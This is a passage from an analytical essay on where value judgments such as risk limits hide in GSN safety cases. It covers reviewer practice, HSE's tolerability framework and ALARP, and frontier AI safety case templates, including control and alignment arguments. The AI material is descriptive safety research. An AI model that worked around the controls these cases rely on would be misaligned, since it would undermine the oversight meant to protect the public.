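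**The integrity levels.** SCSC itself remarks that a reader could reasonably question whether SIL 4 and SIL 2 are appropriate to the hazards, and that this might lead to a demand for a justification. Opening the guidelines behind C5 would show what such a justification has to include. As *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) explains, engineers arrive at a SIL by first testing each risk against tolerability criteria to decide whether to reduce it. Another of O'Reilly's solutions gives the arithmetic:

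- One process failure in ten would kill somebody.
- The tolerable death rate is one in 100,000 per year, so the tolerable rate of unprotected process failures is one in 10,000 per year.
- The process actually fails about once in 20 years, or 0.05 times a year.
- The protection system may therefore fail on at most 0.0001/0.05 of the occasions when it has to act, or 2 in 1,000, which corresponds to SIL 2.

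If the tolerable death rate were ten times lower, the answer would be 2 in 10,000, which corresponds to SIL 3, even though nothing about the process would have changed. "Developed to SIL 2" is a factual claim about how engineers built something, but "SIL 2 is appropriate" depends on how many deaths are tolerable.

A1, the assumption about hazards, contains no obviously evaluative word, so a search for such words will miss it. But suppose a failure of the control system could also poison a river without hurting anyone. Two engineers who both know this could disagree about A1, because one thinks the list of hazards should include the damage to the river and the other thinks it should cover only harm to people. If the document behind C4 defines "hazard" in a way that settles what the author meant, the value judgment is in that definition.

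The diagram has no strategy between the top goal, G1, and the two goals beneath it, G2 and G3. The step from those two goals to G1 assumes that a system is acceptably safe if its hazards are sufficiently mitigated and its software meets the appropriate SIL. This premise leaves out what the system is for. A reviewer might agree with G2 and G3 and still reject G1, because the system does so little good that even a small risk isn't worth taking. The author may have considered this elsewhere, but no element of the diagram refers to it.

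### A false alarm and a miss

The search can also mark statements that are purely factual. SCSC's sample justification, that "Domain Standard 123" permits a way of assigning SILs, is factual even though "permits" sounds normative, because two people who agree about what is in the standard have nothing left to dispute. The value premise is in the next step, that a method permitted by the standard is good enough for this system, and this is the claim an author would need to defend.

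The five steps also miss a value premise in the control-system diagram, between G5 and the fault tree analysis beneath it. Suppose the analysis gives a best estimate of four in ten million per year for H2, but the true figure could plausibly be as high as three in a million. One engineer relies on the best estimate and asserts G5. Another, thinking of the harm a catastrophic accident would do, wants every plausible value to be below the limit before asserting it. This is Rudner's problem, because the engineers agree about the analysis but not about whether it is good enough to support G5.

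The value premise is in the arrow from the goal to the solution. Under SCSC's rules, that arrow asserts that the evidence "is sufficient to establish the truth of the claim", and "sufficient" is the evaluative word. Neither element contains such a word, no context element cites the analysis, and there is no strategy to question. Asking about two people who agree on all the facts doesn't help either, because they would know H2's true rate and would agree about G5. A reviewer can find the premise by asking the fifth question about arrows to solutions as well as about strategies, although a full safety case may contain hundreds of these arrows.

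## Whether reviewers examine these value judgments

The five-step search finds most of the value premises in a diagram, but reviewers may never do a search like it. Rewriting a value judgment as a goal will not help much if reviewers rarely examine value judgments anywhere. It will help only if they examine goals more closely than justifications, assumptions and context elements.

### What SCSC asks of reviewers

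SCSC's standard describes a review in stages, adapted from a procedure that Kelly published in 2007. The reviewer should:

1. Understand the argument, by picking out its claims, strategies, assumptions, context and evidence.
2. Check its form, looking for circular reasoning, unsupported claims and fragments that connect to nothing.
3. Check that it is explicit enough to follow, and ask for more strategies or context elements if it is not.
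4. Criticize it, by asking whether the premises together are strong enough to support the conclusion.
5. Audit the evidence, by checking that each item exists, supports its claim and deserves trust.

A reviewer will probably catch a vague verdict at the third stage and ask what "acceptably safe" means. Once the author adds a context element that defines it, the argument passes that stage, no matter how lax the definition is.

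SCSC gives six criteria for the fourth stage. The last column of the table shows them applied to the small plant safety case, in which hazard H has a yearly probability below one in a million.

| Criterion | What the reviewer asks | Applied to the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | How much of the conclusion do the argument and evidence cover? | Are there hazards besides H? |
| Dependency | Are separate lines of evidence really independent? | Do two estimates of H's frequency share a faulty model? |
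| Definition | Is the argument too tightly or too loosely constrained? | Is the plant safe only under unrealistic operating conditions? |
| Directness | Does the evidence address the conclusion directly? | Did the author analyze the plant, or only describe how engineers designed it? |
| Relevance | Does the evidence bear on this conclusion at all? | Does the fault tree describe the current version of the plant? |
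| Robustness | Would the conclusion survive changes in the evidence? | How far below the limit is H's frequency? |

None of the six covers whether a one-in-a-million risk is acceptable or who is entitled to decide that. Robustness concerns the distance from the limit, not the choice of limit. A reviewer could stretch some of the others, for instance by rejecting a limit borrowed from another industry as irrelevant, but SCSC's examples don't suggest this use. They include a system that is safe only on Tuesdays and an argument that a system is safe because the sky is blue.

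SCSC later gives more promising advice, telling reviewers to look for circumstances in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. In its example, the inference that a driver traveling at 80 mph is breaking the speed limit fails if the road is private. A reviewer who tried this on the plant might think of a case in which H is as rare as the author claims but the neighbors are owed a lower risk, and so find the missing value premise. But SCSC also advises restraint, because someone can always find an objection of this kind to an argument that falls short of proof. A reviewer could easily drop an objection about the neighbors for that reason.

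SCSC recommends that early reviews include the people who will eventually accept or reject the system. They often can't approve an interim conclusion, so the aim is a "non-negative" response, meaning they have found no serious flaw so far. If a regulator's staff see a risk limit at such a review and don't comment on it, the author may later treat their silence as approval.

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) does ask for reasons. It says that a case should communicate its acceptability criteria "together with their justification", and that the case's readers may include members of the public. An author who states a limit without giving reasons does not follow this guidance, whichever element contains the limit. However, the guidance also allows an assertion without evidence if its truth is self-evident to practitioners in the field. A limit may be self-evident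 to engineers who have worked with it for years but not to people who live beside the plant.

The UK Ministry of Defence treats assumptions as temporary and tells projects to replace early ones with evidence from testing and analysis. This works for an assumption about how often a valve sticks, but no test result can replace the assumption that a one-in-a-million risk is tolerable. That will still be an assumption at the end of the project. Reviewers might notice it because few others remain, or they might take it for another one that the project never got around to replacing.

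### What software checks

Software can do some of the checks on an argument's form. *Basic usage* lists all 28 checks made by gsn2x, a program that draws GSN diagrams from text files. They all concern the types of elements and the links between them. For example, every element needs a unique identifier, no goal may support itself through a loop, and a justification may not support a goal. Each element must contain some text, but none of the checks depends on what the text means.

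If an author enters "A one-in-a-million yearly risk is tolerable" as a goal with nothing beneath it, gsn2x prints a warning, but it prints none if the author enters the same sentence as an assumption. The author can easily remove the warning by marking the goal as undeveloped or attaching any item of evidence, even an irrelevant one.

By default, gsn2x also writes out a list of all the evidence in a safety case. It can count the assumptions but has no option to list them. A reviewer who works from these files will see each piece of evidence, such as a fault tree, by name, but will see at most the number of assumptions.

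Other tools may do more. In *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016) worked on automatic detection because reviewers were checking by hand and needed expensive expertise. A language model can read the text of an element, so a reviewer could use one to flag statements that two people might disagree about even if they agreed on the facts. This would work as easily for contextual elements as for goals, though it would save little work if the model flagged half the diagram.

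### What reviewers found in real safety cases

*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) reports what two reviewers found in three published safety cases. One supported a plan to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe, another concerned a proposed store for radioactive waste in Swiss clay, and the third was a preliminary study for a single safety case covering European airspace. For the two aviation cases, the reviewers read mainly the GSN diagrams, which filled nine pages in one case and two in the other. They worked separately and then agreed on which of their comments identified real fallacies.

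| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Distinct fallacies | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft separation | 15 | 18 | 29 | 4 |
| Radioactive waste | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| European airspace | 10 | 8 | 14 | 4 |

The last column is calculated by subtraction from the other three, and the waste figure for reviewer A excludes a third comment that the reviewers later withdrew. Only 8 of the 45 fallacies were found by both reviewers. Greenwell and colleagues were not trying to measure agreement, and the reviewers differed partly because reviewer A stopped marking a recurring bad inference while reviewer B marked it every time. But in the aircraft-separation case each reviewer also marked two misleading passages, and they were not the same two. Reviewers overlook a good deal, so a value judgment can go unexamined for reasons unrelated to its placement.

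None of the fallacies that Greenwell and colleagues describe concerns how much risk is acceptable, although the cases they reviewed involved such judgments. The airspace study proposed arguments for preserving the current level of safety to support its top goal that "the airspace is safe", which assumes that the current level is good enough. The aircraft-separation plan would let more planes fly, so anyone who accepts an added risk from it has to decide what the extra flights are worth. The reviewers didn't mention these points, but this is only weak evidence that they missed them, because their task was to examine the form of the arguments and not the safety of the systems.

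From this exercise and five general lists of fallacies, Greenwell and colleagues compiled a list of 33 for people who write or review safety cases. It has no entry for a missing value premise, or for inferring that a risk is acceptable from facts alone. A few entries would cover particular abuses. "Circular definition" means defining a key term so that a claim becomes trivially true, as when an author defines "acceptably safe" as whatever failure rate the plant achieves. "Appeal to common practice" would presumably apply when an author's only defense of a limit is that everybody uses it.

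The waste case shows that reviewers do sometimes question assumptions. It relied on the assumption that anyone who disturbed the store in the future would have roughly today's technology. The reviewers objected that unforeseen inventions might undermine the analysis, while admitting that it was hard to see how to avoid the assumption. Their doubt was factual, and they did not ask how much protection people today owe to somebody who digs into the clay thousands of years from now. The waste case was also written in prose, so it is unclear whether they would have paid the same attention to an assumption shown as an oval at the edge of a diagram.

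### What practitioners report

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases about how they decide whether to trust one. All 19 used some form of review. Twelve used defeaters, which are explicit reasons for doubting part of an argument, and nine used checklists. Only five examined each reasoning step. Several of the value premises in the control-system diagram are in the steps between elements, so a reviewer who reads only the boxes will miss them. However, the interviewees were describing their own habits, and a reviewer's checklist may well include a question about risk limits.

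Other research describes practice without testing what reviewers notice. *Current Practices in Constructing and Evaluating Assurance Cases With Applications to Aviation* (Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, 2015), a report for NASA, presents twelve uses of assurance cases and reviews methods of evaluating them. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), based on interviews with nine practitioners, lists four common criticisms of safety cases, including confirmation bias, the tendency to look for information that supports what one already believes.

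The best-known example of that bias is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had presumed the aircraft was safe. In a passage that the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group quotes, Haddon-Cave remarks that safety cases tend to give "the answer that the customer or designer wants". The review also warns users of GSN and CAE against assuming the conclusion instead of analyzing the risk.

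The errors behind the Nimrod accident were mainly factual, since a proper analysis should have found the danger. The accident therefore doesn't show that anyone hid a value judgment in a contextual element. It does suggest how such a judgment might go unexamined, because people who already believe an aircraft is safe have little reason to ask how much risk its crew should bear.

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group discusses safety engineer Nancy Leveson's proposal that certification concentrate on trying to show that a system is unsafe. The group worries that this would replace one bias with another and would rather have authors argue both sides. Either approach could help with value premises. If a company pays someone to argue that the plant is unsafe, and the evidence about hazard H turns out to be sound, that person can only attack the limit, which is a value premise.

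The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group also points to the UK nuclear regulator's definition of a safety case. Under this definition, a safety case must describe the risks and the reasonably practicable measures against them, but apparently need not state that the site is safe. The working group presumes that the license holder makes that judgment after reading the case. The license holder can be asked to explain the judgment, but the people who write the case still decide which measures are "reasonably practicable".

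### An experiment that would test the effect of placement

No experiment seems to have compared how reviewers treat the same value premise in a goal versus in a contextual element. The written procedures and the gsn2x warning give some reason to expect a difference, but neither shows what reviewers do when they read a diagram.

A researcher could test whether reviewers examine value judgments by writing four versions of a short safety case. Each version would put the sentence "A one-in-a-thousand yearly risk of death is tolerable for the plant's neighbors" in a different element: a context, an assumption, a justification or an undeveloped goal. Many reviewers would question this limit if they noticed it. The researcher would randomly assign practicing reviewers to versions and, without mentioning values, ask them to review the case as they normally would. Assessors who did not know which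 version each reviewer had read would count how many questioned the limit, how many asked for reasons and how many recommended accepting the plant.

Each version should also contain a factual error, placed in a goal for half the reviewers and in a contextual element for the rest. If reviewers missed both the error and the limit more often in contextual elements, the cause would be those elements in general. If placement affected only the limit, the cause would be something about value judgments. A fifth version could put reasons beneath the goal. Those reasons might give reviewers something to criticize, but if they reassured reviewers instead, turning a value premise into a supported goal would reduce scrutiny.

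The study would need a modest number of reviewers, but more than existing work has used. Suppose 60% of reviewers would question the limit when it appears in a goal and 30% when it appears in an assumption. The researcher would need about 42 reviewers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Greenwell and colleagues had two reviewers. Language models could review all the versions cheaply, but their results would not show how human reviewers behave.

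### Demanding confidence in a context link

GSN already has two optional extensions that could bring a value judgment in a contextual element under review. One is the assurance claim point, a small solid square that directs the reader to a separate argument for having confidence in whatever it marks. An author can put the square on either kind of link. If it is on the link from "Plant is acceptably safe" to "Tolerability targets", the separate argument would have to show that these targets are appropriate for this plant. The square can also go on a context element that refers to a document, in which case the argument has to show that the document is trustworthy.

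SCSC's diagram for the insulin pump case has nine squares, two of which concern the definitions of "adequately safe" and "routine use". SCSC works through the arguments for only two of the nine, and neither definition is among them. Both arguments are about the pump's design documentation. One considers whether the word processor corrupted the document or somebody used the wrong version, and the other considers whether patients have altered their pumps. For each, SCSC looks for counter-evidence and then considers how much the rest of the safety case depends on the point. A fault in the word processor matters little, for example, because tests of the pump would reveal most errors in the design document.

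The same method could work for the definition of "adequately safe". The doubt would be that a pump can meet the definition and still be too dangerous for the people who rely on it. A stricter limit in another country or objections from patients might count as counter-evidence. The rest of the case depends entirely on the definition, and no later test of the pump could show that the limit was too lax. An author who followed SCSC's method honestly would have to give reasons for the limit, even if it were placed in a context element.

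But an author can also satisfy the square without discussing whether the limit is acceptable. Graydon points out that the 2011 proposal for these squares gives no testable definition of "appropriate" or "trustworthy", beyond relating trustworthiness to "freedom from flaw". Someone defending the tolerability targets could show that the document is the current edition, has no misprints and covers plants of this type, even if nobody living near the plant would accept the limit.

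### Challenging an assumption

The other extension, which SCSC calls the dialectic extension, lets critics add their objections to the diagram. A goal or an item of evidence can challenge any element or link, and a dashed arrow with an open head runs from it to its target. If the challenge succeeds, the author draws a cross through the target.

Suppose the plant's safety case holds "A one-in-a-million yearly risk is tolerable" as an assumption, and a reviewer thinks this unfair to the neighbors. The reviewer draws a new goal, "A one-in-a-million yearly risk is not tolerable for the plant's neighbors", with a dashed arrow to the assumption. Under SCSC's rules the challenge is complete only when an argument with evidence supports that goal, so the reviewer adds three more goals beneath it:

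- The company applies the one-in-a-million limit to its own paid workers.
- The neighbors did not choose the risk and get nothing from the plant.
- People who neither choose a risk nor benefit from it are owed a stricter limit than paid workers.

The company's safety policy can support the first of these goals, and a survey of residents can support the second. The third is a value premise, and the challenge needs one for the same reason the original safety case did. The reviewer has to defend it, perhaps by finding other industries that set stricter limits for bystanders and explaining why they are right to.

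The burden of proof therefore falls on the reviewer. The author wrote one sentence and gave no support for it, as the notation allows, but the reviewer has to build a small safety argument against it to get it removed. If the author had written the sentence as a goal, the reviewer could have just pointed out that it had no support.

The author can also dispute the reviewer's challenge. Suppose the author uses records showing that the plant pays for the neighbors' school to challenge the claim that they get nothing from it. If this counter-challenge succeeds and the reviewer has no other argument, the original challenge fails and the assumption counts as valid again. The assumption still has no support, because the author has only shown that one objection to it was wrong.

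If the challenge stands, somebody has to decide how much of the argument it undermines, and SCSC leaves that to expert judgment. In one SCSC example, a goal still holds after losing one of its three supporting goals, though with weaker support. The plant's top goal could not hold after losing this premise, because the argument has no other premise about what is tolerable. The author can also leave the challenge in the finished diagram. SCSC notes that challenges left there may represent doubts that people have accepted, but accepting a doubt about the neighbors' safety is another value judgment, and whoever makes it needs the authority to do so.

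A limit in a context element is harder to challenge, because neither a definition nor a label such as "Tolerability targets" is a claim that the reviewer could disprove. The reviewer would have to challenge the link instead, by arguing that this definition or document is the wrong one for a plant with neighbors. SCSC warns that critics can easily challenge the wrong part of a diagram, for instance by attacking sound evidence when the fault is in how the author used it.

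The notation creates this burden, but a reviewer with enough power can ignore it. A regulator who doubts the limit can ask "Why is this tolerable?" and refuse to accept the safety case until the author answers. An engineer hired by the neighbors to review the same case can ask the same question, but the author doesn't have to answer.

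## Risk limits taken from a regulator

The reasons a risk is tolerable may not need to be in the diagram. Suppose the context element beside "Plant is acceptably safe" cites a limit that a public body set after an inquiry and defended in print. An author who is asked "Why is this tolerable?" could answer with the public body's reasons, which anyone can read and criticize even though they are outside the safety case.

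It makes sense to leave the reasons for a risk limit with the regulator. The engineers who write a safety case have no special standing to decide how much danger people living near the plant should bear, and their employer has an interest in the answer. If every company argued for its own limit, some neighbors would get less protection than others because the company near them argued more persuasively. A public body can hold hearings, consult on a draft and answer to elected politicians, which no review of a single safety case could match. Copying the same reasons into hundreds of safety cases would also lengthen them without improving the reasons.

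### From Sizewell B to a general framework

Britain's framework for tolerable risk is a good test of this argument because its history is unusually public. It began with a plan to build the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield led the public inquiry from January 1983 to March 1985 and reported in *Sizewell B Public Inquiry* (1987). He found that people had too little information to understand the basis on which the state regulated nuclear safety, so he recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of workplace safety, publish guidelines on how much risk workers and the public should tolerate from nuclear power stations.

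The result was HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which came out on February 4, according to Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament. HSE wrote it for the general public, and the commission that oversaw HSE invited comments and published them all. A second inquiry, into a proposed station at Hinkley Point and led by Michael Barnes, examined the document closely and accepted most of it. HSE issued a revised edition in 1992. It then extended the approach to other industries in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), after a draft drew more than 150 responses.

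In the 1992 edition, HSE describes judgments about how much risk is tolerable as "not matters for experts alone" and leaves the final judgment to the people who have to bear the risk.

### Three regions and their boundaries

HSE divides risks into three regions. If a risk is in the unacceptable region, HSE would rule out the activity whatever its benefits, unless somebody can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue. Risks in the broadly acceptable region are so small that HSE would not usually press for further reductions. The tolerable region lies between these two. People put up with a risk there in return for some benefit, on the understanding that someone has assessed it properly, keeps it as low as reasonably practicable and reviews it periodically.

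"Tolerable" is a weaker word than "acceptable". HSE explains that people who accept a risk are prepared to take it more or less as it is, while people who tolerate one expect somebody to keep watching it and reduce it further where possible.

The boundaries are yearly risks of death for one person:

| Boundary | Yearly risk | HSE's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above this, for workers | 1 in 1,000 | About the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepts |
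| Unacceptable above this, for the public | 1 in 10,000 | Ten times stricter than for workers, and about the average risk of dying in traffic |
| Broadly acceptable below this, for both | 1 in 1,000,000 | A very small addition to life's ordinary risks, similar to that of electrocution at home |

The upper limits are loose. In 1999–2000 the average death rate in agriculture, forestry and related work was 1 in 12,984, about a thirteenth of the limit for workers. An average can hide individuals in much greater danger, but HSE itself says the limits "rarely bite". Most of the protection comes from the duty to reduce risks further.

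Authors can easily misuse a regulator's limits. Suppose a context element defines "acceptably safe" as "below HSE's limit of 1 in 1,000 per year", and the argument shows that the plant meets this definition. HSE's limit is the point at which a risk to workers becomes intolerable. A risk just below it is tolerable only if the company has also done everything reasonably practicable to reduce it, and the argument contains no goal about that. The author has therefore attributed to HSE a judgment it did not make, that any risk below the limit is acceptable.

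### Reasonable practicability and gross disproportion

British law requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually express this duty as keeping risks as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. HSE takes this to mean that an employer must pay for a safety measure unless the expense is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The higher the risk, the more an employer has to spend in proportion to it. For risks near the bottom of the tolerable region, further spending may not be worthwhile.

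An invented example shows how the word "gross" can change a decision. Suppose a safety measure would remove a yearly risk of death of 3 in 10,000 from each of ten workers for 20 years. On average it would prevent 0.06 deaths. If the company values preventing one death at £2 million, the measure is worth £120,000. At a price of £150,000, the measure would fail an ordinary cost-benefit comparison. Under HSE's test the company would probably still have to buy it, because £150,000 is not grossly more than £120,000.

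No statute sets the point at which the company could refuse. The duty would end at £360,000 if "grossly" meant three times the benefit, and at £1.2 million if it meant ten times. A context element containing only "ALARP, as defined in law" therefore leaves two value judgments open: how much preventing a death is worth, and how far the comparison should favor safety.

Some lawyers doubt that the comparison should favor safety. The law firm Burges Salmon quotes a 2011 Supreme Court judgment that called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the words of a statute. It also reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which the prime minister commissioned to review nuclear regulation, wants a test of what is proportionate to the level of risk. The UK government's response, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), promises to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation while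 maintaining the level of protection. If the law ever required only safety measures whose costs do not exceed their benefits, the company in the example could refuse the £150,000 measure without changing the wording of its diagram.

### A yearly risk of 3 in 10,000

Suppose a plant has one hazard, which occurs once in a thousand years on average and kills an exposed person in 30% of cases. If someone is always there when it occurs, their yearly risk of death is

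0.001 × 0.3 = 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000.

The limit is 10 in 10,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public. This risk is therefore tolerable for a worker, as long as it is also ALARP, but it is three times the limit for a neighbor. Which verdict applies to the plant depends on who is exposed and on what terms, and further engineering analysis of the hazard would not settle that.

The terms matter because HSE's stricter limit covers people whom others expose to danger "in the wider interest of society", while the looser one covers workers, who are paid. A farmhand who spends every day in the field beside the plant's fence is a worker, but the plant's operator does not pay them, train them or ask whether they mind. The stricter limit seems right here, because an arrangement between the operator and its own staff could justify the looser one, but merely having a job could not. A cleaner who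 works at the plant for an outside contractor is a harder case, especially if nobody has told them about the hazard. An author who cites "HSE tolerability limits" as context has not said which limit applies to either person.

The calculation also depends on how long a person is present. Someone who is at the plant for 40 of the 168 hours in a week has a yearly risk of about 0.7 in 10,000, which is below even the limit for the public. A company could exploit this by dividing one full-time post among several part-time workers. Each would have a lower risk, but the expected number of deaths would be the same.

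HSE foresaw a similar trick, in which an employer periodically dismisses and replaces workers so that nobody is exposed for long. To prevent it, HSE assesses the risk to a hypothetical person who stands in a fixed relation to the hazard. For a nuclear site, this might be a child who never leaves the nearest house. Choosing the hypothetical person means deciding whom the limit is meant to protect, and HSE expects a justification for that choice specific to the plant.

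HSE's method also avoids the problem of the plant with 300 hazards because it adds up the risks from all the significant failures at an installation before comparing the total with a limit. Four independent hazards like the one in the example would together give a worker a yearly risk of about 12 in 10,000, which is above the limit.

### Hansson's criticisms

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that no limit on the size of a risk can settle whether imposing it is right. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Hansson starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to have others expose them to a risk of harm. Others may override this right only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Applying this idea means asking who gains from the risk, whether the people exposed had any say, and whether they receive anything in return.

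The limit for the public caps the risk to any one person, but it does not control the **distribution** of risk. A company could still put a risk of 9 in 100,000 on a poor district for the benefit of a rich one. HSE recognizes this problem and gives the example of a dam, which endangers the people nearby while people farther away share the benefits. It replies partly that the upper limits reflect an unconditional right to a certain level of protection, so gains to other people cannot normally justify exceeding them. It also allows that a low risk may be unacceptable if it affects vulnerable groups unfairly. The second reply is better, but it works only if somebody examines how the risks and benefits of the particular plant are distributed, and a reviewer who sees only a number in a context element has no reason to do that.

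People who live near a plant have not usually consented to its risks. HSE answers that when a risk affects many people, a society has to decide through public discussion, representative institutions and legal processes. Hansson also rejects requiring consent from everyone exposed, because giving each person a veto would make almost any activity impossible. The remaining disagreement is about whether a national decision can replace giving the people who live beside a particular plant a say. The Sizewell inquiry considered only one station, so a company that cites the resulting framework for a chemical works elsewhere has not given its neighbors a hearing.

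HSE's limits also stay the same whether or not a company compensates its neighbors, though Hansson counts compensation as one way to make an unfair arrangement less unfair. A defender of HSE could reply that protection should not be for sale, because the people most likely to accept money for a serious danger are those who need the money most. That is a good reason not to relax the upper limit in exchange for payment, but it doesn't justify giving nothing to people whose risk is below the limit.

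In *Fallacies of Risk* (2004), Hansson also criticizes a common way of defending limits, which he calls the "sheer size fallacy": inferring that people should accept a risk because it is smaller than one they already accept. People accept the danger of traffic because they want to travel, but they get no comparable benefit from a gas leak at a neighboring plant.

HSE's reasoning comes close to this fallacy. It says that large groups of workers ordinarily accept a risk of about 1 in 1,000, and concludes that adopting this figure as the limit for workers "seems therefore reasonable". That conclusion also needs a premise about whether those workers had decent alternatives. HSE does warn elsewhere that people may view two equal risks differently, because they dread one more or have less choice about it. Its comparisons make the limits easier to understand but do not justify them on their own.

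People who consider the limits too strict rely on similar comparisons. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which used to be part of HSE, derived a radiation target from the one-in-a-million boundary. On the standard model, each sievert of radiation adds 5 percentage points to a person's risk of death, so a risk of one in a million corresponds to 0.02 millisieverts a year. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) calls this overly conservative, because the average person in Britain already receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year. It also mentions that a transatlantic flight adds about 0.08 millisieverts. But passengers choose to fly and benefit from the trip. The comparison shows that the dose is small, which matters when deciding how much to spend on reducing it, but it doesn't show that a neighbor ought to accept the dose.

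### When citing a limit is enough

An author can cite a national risk limit in a context element, without arguing for it from scratch, if a body entitled to set the limit did so for this kind of risk, published its reasons and still stands by it.

HSE's limits depend on the kind of risk and the kind of decision. HSE treats an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above once in 5,000 years. It based this criterion on a study of industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, and warns that it may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. HSE advises against most new housing developments near a chemical plant if the yearly risk of death there would exceed 10 in a million. This is ten times stricter than its general limit for the public, because refusing permission for unbuilt houses costs much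 less than making an existing plant safer. HSE describes its numbers as guidelines rather than "rigid benchmarks". It wrote its 2001 document to explain its own decisions, not to instruct companies, but welcomes companies that want to follow its approach, provided they allow for that difference.

HSE had duties under an act of Parliament, and the commission above it included members representing employers, employees, local authorities and the public. The company with the tunnel described earlier had no such standing when it drew up its own table of tolerable frequencies. Even a regulator's authority can be disputed. ALARP is law, but the three regions and their boundaries are only the regulators' policy. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce argues that the government should define the national standard instead, partly because regulators cannot take the climate benefits of nuclear power into account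 in individual decisions. People writing safety cases for frontier AI have no comparable public limit to cite, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus in the field.

Published reasons let a reviewer check whether a limit suits the case at hand. HSE's reason for the workers' limit concerns people who take dangerous jobs, so a reviewer can see that it would not justify the same limit for hospital patients. Sometimes the published reason is weak. For example, HSE says only that "it seems clear" that the public's limit should be at least ten times stricter than the workers' limit. An author whose verdict depends on that factor of ten may have to add their own reasons.

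The British framework shows how quickly it can become uncertain whether a regulator's risk limit is still in force. In March 2026 the UK government kept the framework but promised an expert panel to define its terms for the nuclear industry by June. On July 27 ONR (2026) was still waiting for the panel's findings when it proposed raising its figure for people outside a nuclear site from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year. On the standard model, this raises the corresponding yearly risk from one in a million to five in a million. ONR based its proposal mainly on the doses around nuclear sites, how accurately they can be measured and the expectations set by radiation law. It gave no new account of how much risk a neighbor should tolerate.

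Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that the clarification of risk definitions was more than 90 days late at the end of September. The Nuclear Industry Association (2026) gave December 2026 as the expected date for ONR's final version. Under the draft, inspectors would use the new figures to decide where to direct their attention, and the figures are not targets for companies. A safety case that cites "ONR dose target" without naming an edition could soon be relying on an outdated number for a purpose that ONR rejects.

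A better context element for the plant in the example would read "HSE limit on individual risk of death for workers: 1 in 1,000 per year (2001 edition)". This citation would not show that everyone exposed is a worker on the terms HSE had in mind, that the total risk from all the plant's hazards is below the limit, or that the company has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The argument would need separate goals for these claims.

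## Acceptable risk in safety case templates for frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have no public risk limit to cite. Researchers have been publishing templates and sketches of safety cases for these models since 2024. The systems they describe are hypothetical, but each template still needs a way to deal with the missing limit.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the possible arguments for a model's safety into four kinds. A developer can argue that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe (inability), that the developer's restrictions prevent one (control), that the model would not cause one even though it could (trustworthiness), or that a credible AI adviser vouches for the model (deference). They expected developers to rely on these arguments in roughly that order as models became more capable.

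Later work has roughly followed that order. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an argument that a model poses no unacceptable risk because it crosses none of several capability "red lines", but does not claim that such an argument would be sufficient. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) develops a detailed inability argument about cyberattacks. By May 2025 some models were too capable for arguments of this kind, so *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) starts with an assistant that would be dangerous without safeguards and argues that its safeguards keep the risk low. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), published the same month and written mainly at the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives the first detailed trustworthiness argument.

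In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticized this work for using the term "safety case" without following enough of the safety case method. Their example, from the university where GSN began, covers development and monitoring as well as the decision to deploy.

| Template | Notation | Top claim | Where the limit is | What supports it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
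| Clymer and colleagues, 2024 | GSN | The AI systems "won't cause a catastrophe" | Definitions in the prose, with 0.1% as an example | Nothing for 0.1%; an aviation risk matrix for stricter limits on worse outcomes | Bias and other harms short of a catastrophe |
| Goemans and colleagues, 2024 | CAE | "There is no unacceptable cyber risk" | Not stated | An assumption that somebody else has set it | More frequent attacks at the same level of skill |
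| Clymer and colleagues, 2025 | Nested claims and evidence | The assistant "does not pose risk above a certain level" | A threshold, T, with no value | The developer's own risk levels, turned into numbers | Smaller harms, and attacks too fast for the developer to respond |
| Buhl and colleagues, 2025 | CAE | The agent "will not cause unacceptable outcomes" | A list of three threats | Experts' advice on whether the list is complete | Harm from research that is correct |
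| Feakins and colleagues, 2026 | GSN | "Frontier AI System does not lead to catastrophic impact" | Definitions beside the top goal | No reasons in the text | All but two example hazards |

### Defining a catastrophe

The 2024 framework by Clymer and colleagues defines a catastrophe as "large-scale devastation of a specified severity", such as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A safety case must show that the probability of the AI systems causing a catastrophe is below an acceptable threshold, for example 0.1%. The threshold applies to a "deployment window", the period for which a regulator has approved the systems.

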